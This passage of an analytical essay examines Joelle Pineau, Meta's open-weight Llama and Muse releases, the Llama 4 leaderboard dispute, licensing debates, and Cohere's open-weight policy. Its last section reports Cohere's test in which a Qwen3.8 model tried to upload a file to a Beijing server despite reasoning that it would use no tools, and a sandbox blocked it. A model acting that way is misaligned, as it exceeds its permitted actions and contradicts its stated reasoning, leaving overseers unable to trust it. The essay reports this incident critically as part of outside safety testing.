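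Lambert and Brand also report that Llama's share of the text processed by open models on OpenRouter, a service that runs models for developers, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Their data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so the zero means Llama had dropped out of the top ten.

Most Llama downloads are of models that FAIR did not lead. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026. The Llama models on those lists total about 485 million downloads for the third generation and 52 million for Llama 2. The count misses the first Llama and the early months of Llama 2, so it understates FAIR's share, but the product group's models account for most of the later adoption.

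### Did Llama lead to the Chinese models?

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they descend partly from Llama. The first technical reports on Qwen (2023) and DeepSeek's language models (2024) both describe designs that largely follow Llama's. DeepSeek also fine-tuned a Llama model on the output of R1, its reasoning model, and the resulting model had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026.

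Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's design combined ideas from GPT-3, Google's PaLM and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX. EleutherAI had also released open weights before Meta released OPT. Chinese companies might have arrived at similar models without Llama, though probably later.

People switched to the Chinese models for reasons that have little to do with Meta's example. According to Lambert and Brand, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in users' ratings in December 2024, four months before Llama 4. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models the following summer. Qwen also comes in many sizes, some small enough to run on cheap hardware. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers combined.

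The use of open-weight models also varies with geography. Among papers that used one model family in 2026, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. A stronger preference for openness among Chinese researchers can't alone explain this pattern, because it should have led them to use more of the other open models too. Dunivin concludes that the growth of open-weight models in science is not a general turn towards open science.

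These figures cover users, so they aren't evidence of why Alibaba or DeepSeek chose to release weights. Llama may have influenced that choice by showing how quickly outsiders would adopt and improve a free model. Llama's technical influence is much better documented.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 over a weekend in April 2025, and researchers soon complained of a rushed launch, too little transparency and possibly inflated scores. The main dispute concerned Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having visitors enter a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Meta advertised a high score there for Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, but the score came from a version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta's announcement did label that version as experimental.

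Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before the release, or 43 counting the site's separate ranking for image tasks. The site let some developers test many variants and publish only the score they chose. This inflates published scores even when the variants are equally good, because chance affects every score and the highest has usually benefited more from it.

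To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a developer could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

It is less clear how much a developer could gain from testing dozens of variants. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Singh and colleagues also could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they didn't show how much selection had raised Llama 4's ranking.

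Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. The paper acknowledges that Cohere competes on the same leaderboard, and says the authors began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than rivals' models. Pineau was not an author and joined Cohere four months after the study came out. The site's organisers disputed the findings and denied treating developers unfairly.

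Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran GenAI, denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions and attributed the uneven quality people reported to software that still needed adjusting. That did not answer the complaint about private variants. In January 2026, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had not led the work and was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach to AI, but he was Meta's chief AI scientist when the work was done, and his account fits what outsiders had found with Maverick.

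In 2017, Henderson, Pineau and their co-authors had criticised much the same practice in some papers, which reported only the best few of a larger number of runs. By that standard, Meta should have disclosed how many variants it tested and how it chose among them. Meta did not have to do so under the conference checklist, because it released Llama 4 with a blog post and a technical summary instead of a paper for review.

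Pineau's responsibility for this looks small, since GenAI built Llama 4 and she ran FAIR. She announced her resignation days before the release, which led to speculation about her reasons. She told Goldman that "the time was simply right for me personally" and that she remained enthusiastic about Meta's AI work.

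## The charge that openness served Meta's business, and the replies

Pineau made her case for openness in the 2024 interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, while she was running FAIR. She argued that researchers who know from the start that outsiders will examine their work take more care over what data they use, how they test a model and what harm it might do. Once a model is released, academics and startups find flaws that the developers missed, and some send back improvements, such as better safety measures or ways to speed up training. Many researchers also want to publish, because science builds on earlier work, so a lab that lets them can hire and keep better people.

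She also explained why Meta lost so little by being open. A company that publishes a method can still use it in its own products, and knowledge about AI spreads quickly anyway. She said the power of Meta's products came from the people using them, not from "having a secret sauce about AI".

The scrutiny argument has a mixed record at Meta. Users found Galactica's flaws within days, which fits Pineau's argument, but the prospect of a public release hadn't made the developers careful enough beforehand. Pineau also limited the argument herself when she said that Meta often released its research models but not necessarily the ones running in its products, because releasing those could expose them to attack. Her interviewer had earlier compared open AI to computer security, where outsiders find weaknesses that a system's designers can't see. By that logic, the product models, which billions of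 people use, need outside testing the most.

Most of the criticism is about Meta's conduct, not Pineau's. It involves her because she spoke for the policy. When she resigned, Fortune's headline called her the face of Meta's approach and put "open-source" in quotation marks.

### What Meta gained

In an internal memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer wrote that Meta was the one clear winner from the Llama leak, because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Most of the new open work used Llama's design, so Meta could put the improvements straight into its own products.

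David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made a broader version of the argument that year in *Open (For Business)*. One of their examples is PyTorch, a free software library for building AI models that was developed at FAIR. When outside developers use a company's tools, their work fits easily into its systems, and the people it hires already know how those systems work.

Zuckerberg has said much the same. He told investors in February 2024 that outsiders' feedback made open software safer and cheaper to run, that such software often became an industry standard, and that openness helped Meta recruit. In a public letter that July, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he added that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and that he didn't want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way.

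The factual part of this charge is hardly in dispute. Pineau had named two of the same benefits, outside improvements and recruitment, as reasons for openness. Her defenders can reply that a commercial motive doesn't cancel a public benefit. A student who fine-tunes Llama for a neglected language has a working model whatever Zuckerberg's reasons were. "Free labour" is also a loose description, since most of these people were working on their own projects, and whatever they published was also available to Meta's rivals. Alibaba and Mistral both gained from Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen later overtook it.

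Meta's business motive does weaken Pineau's own testimony that openness improves research, because she spoke as a Meta vice president, and in the interview she gives examples but no measurements. Her papers on unreliable results predate her job at Meta, which suggests that her interest in the subject was genuine. But the papers argue for fuller reporting and better evaluation, which does not by itself justify releasing the weights of a large language model.

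### Whether "open source" was the right name

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling Llama 2 "open source" as soon as the model came out in July 2023. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release to get separate permission from Meta, and it prohibited a list of uses. Both terms broke the definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude particular users or fields of work. The organisation repeated the objection in 2025 about later versions of Llama.

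Meta's brief description of Llama 2's training data also falls well short of the definition of open source AI that the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024. The definition requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releases that consist only of weights do not meet it, as IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, points out in its guide to model licences. The shortfall is particularly awkward for Pineau because the requirement resembles what she had asked of conference authors since 2019.

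Pineau answered the licensing complaint in The Verge's October 2023 article *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change*. She said that AI models carry more risk than ordinary software and that licences should evolve to fit them, though she deferred to lawyers on the details. She also defended Meta's terms as balancing the benefits of sharing against the possible cost to the business.

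Pineau's point about risk is a reasonable defence of the list of forbidden uses. It doesn't justify the 700-million-user clause, because having more users doesn't make a company more dangerous. The clause affected only a handful of very large competitors. Her second point, about cost to the business, explains the clause much better, but in making it she concedes part of the critics' charge.

Whether the model was called "open source" often made little difference to a small developer, since nearly everyone could use it anyway. The label matters more in law, because the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of some free and open-source models from certain paperwork. A company can therefore benefit from a broad definition of the term. Widder, West and Whittaker argue that companies have used the language of openness to shape regulation in their favour.

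Pineau has co-written a paper that uses more careful wording. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), whose 25 authors also include Henderson, uses "open foundation models" for models whose weights are widely available, and gives Llama 2 as an example. Another co-author, Stefano Maffulli, led the Open Source Initiative when it rejected Llama 2's licence, so the two sides could evidently agree on what Meta had released even though they disagreed about what to call it.

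### Who can build a model

Widder, Whittaker and West returned to the subject in Nature in 2024, with *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that an open model can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But building a leading model takes computing power, data and a great deal of paid human work. A few companies control most of these, and releasing a finished model does not change that.

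Pineau conceded part of this in the MIT Sloan Management Review interview. She said that training a large language model takes thousands of expensive processors and a strong engineering team to keep them running, which is far more feasible in a big company than in a university. She argued that academics should therefore choose questions that suit their means. In her view, they can work with philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists, and ask broader questions than a company would. She noted that outstanding-paper awards at the top conferences still go to both universities and companies.

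The awards are fair evidence that universities still have something to contribute. But Widder and colleagues' complaint is about who decides how the largest models get built, and a prize-winning paper gives a university no say in that.

Open weights give people outside a company real control over running and adapting its models, but not over how those models are developed. A laboratory that wants a model trained on different data, or by a different method, must still find the money to train one or wait for a company to do it.

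Later events support the critics' view of the industry but not their view of Meta. Open releases did not secure Meta's dominance, since Llama lost most of its share of new derivative models within two years. Openness made it easier for a rival to displace Meta, but the largest share went to Alibaba, a huge company that has its own cloud computing business and already had plenty of computing power.

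### Muse Spark

If openness cost Meta little because AI models weren't its product, it might end once they were. Zuckerberg came close to stating that condition in his letter of July 2024, when he explained that Meta could afford to release Llama because selling access to models was not its business. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him that April whether he would give away a model that had cost ten billion dollars, he replied, "As long as it's helping us". Pineau sounded more confident, telling MIT Sloan Management Review that with Zuckerberg's support, she didn't see the commitment stopping "very soon".

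Less than two years later, and almost a year after Pineau left, Meta launched its most powerful model yet without releasing the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered selected partners a private preview through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use a model on Meta's computers. Meta also said it hoped to open-source future versions. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the launch a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy.

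Meta then released some weights after all:

| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No weights |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | August 2026 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | October 2026 | Weights under Meta's own licence |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | No weights |

According to the *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), Meta licensed Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the work with few conditions. The card describes Muse Glimmer as a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark, meaning that Meta used the larger model to train it.

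The terms for the big model are tighter. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes them as "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. The licence also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. Like Llama 2's licence, it fails the Open Source Initiative's test because it bans whole fields of use.

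The revenue clause closely fits the business explanation. By October Meta had its own API for outside developers and a coding tool, Muse Code. A large company that hosts Muse Spark Open for paying customers now competes with Meta, and the clause requires that kind of company to negotiate. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that giving models away didn't undercut Meta's revenue. That is harder to say now that Meta also wants developers to come to it for access.

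Meta has settled on selective release, although some critics expected it to abandon openness altogether. It released Muse Spark Open with open weights but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The open model is a capable one. In Meta's own comparison, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, while Inkling, an American open-weight rival from Thinking Machines Lab, scored 31.1. On one coding test it scored 76.4, behind three Chinese models, including Kimi K3, which scored 85.

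Meta's release of Muse Spark was close to the policy Pineau described in 2024, but in reverse order. She had argued that an early research release let outsiders find problems before a model reached products. Meta put Muse Spark in the Meta AI app first and publicly released the weights of an updated version six months later. Outsiders can still improve the next model, but they could not examine the weights of this one before Meta's users relied on it.

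Companies also have safety reasons to hold weights back. A company can switch off an API, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and Henderson's 2023 experiments showed that a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. Pineau told MIT Sloan Management Review that scenarios of existential risk were "really hypothetical" and that she preferred to work on harms she could measure, such as bias. Kapoor and colleagues, including Pineau and Henderson, gave a more careful answer. They listed the inability to withdraw access among the distinctive risks of open models, and asked how much harm such a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. For most kinds of misuse, they found too little research to say. That is a good reason to reject confident claims of either danger or safety, especially since the models of 2026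 can do far more than those the paper examined. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and said the model met the company's thresholds for release, but published it before the full evaluation report. If a later test finds a serious problem, Meta can correct the next version but not the copies already downloaded.

### Pineau at Cohere

Cohere, where Pineau works, has a different reason to favour open weights. It sells "sovereign" AI to businesses and governments that want to run models on their own computers, out of reach of a foreign supplier. University Affairs presented her as a champion of Canadian digital sovereignty, so her public position again matches her employer's sales pitch.

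Cohere's main release of 2026 has fewer restrictions than Meta's. In May it published the weights of Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, with no revenue threshold and no list of forbidden industries. Cohere promised customers "no vendor lock-in" in its announcement, and said the model could run on one or two data-centre processors, depending on the type. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told VentureBeat that this was the company's first release under the licence. The company has since added *North Mini Code*, which it calls its first open-source coding model.

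The change came nine months after Pineau arrived. She may have argued for it internally, but the public record doesn't show that she did. The announcement quotes Nick Frosst, a co-founder, and BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026) calls him a main champion of the policy. Frosst told BetaKit that open releases empower users and also put Cohere's models in front of consumers, whom the company would otherwise struggle to reach because it sells mainly to businesses.

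In July 2026 Cohere signed an open letter supporting open-weight models that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had posted. Nvidia sells the processors on which most of these models run. Companies gave up little by signing. OpenAI and Google signed too, though they keep their leading models closed, and Meta was among the first 25 signatories while Muse Spark's weights were still private. BetaKit quoted Frosst on why control should belong to the people who use the technology, and did not mention Pineau.

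Three months later, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reported that one of Alibaba's new Qwen3.8 models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, just after its written reasoning had said it would use no tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the file was a short placeholder string and Cohere's sealed test environment blocked the attempt. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and repeating the same request produced a normal answer. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, though researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought training was the more likely cause. Frosst publicly gave a broader warning that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload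 a file to Beijing*.

Cohere competes with Qwen for the customers most likely to worry about this, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a rare event. The test is also a good example of what Pineau meant by outside scrutiny, since Cohere could run Alibaba's model in its own sandbox and record what it did. But the result is hard to reconcile with Cohere's advertising in May, which said that open weights gave Command A+'s users full visibility into its behaviour and "zero hidden backdoors". In October Cohere had Qwen's weights and still couldn't explain what the model had done. The training data and code might have explained it, but releasing the weights did not oblige Alibaba to provide either.
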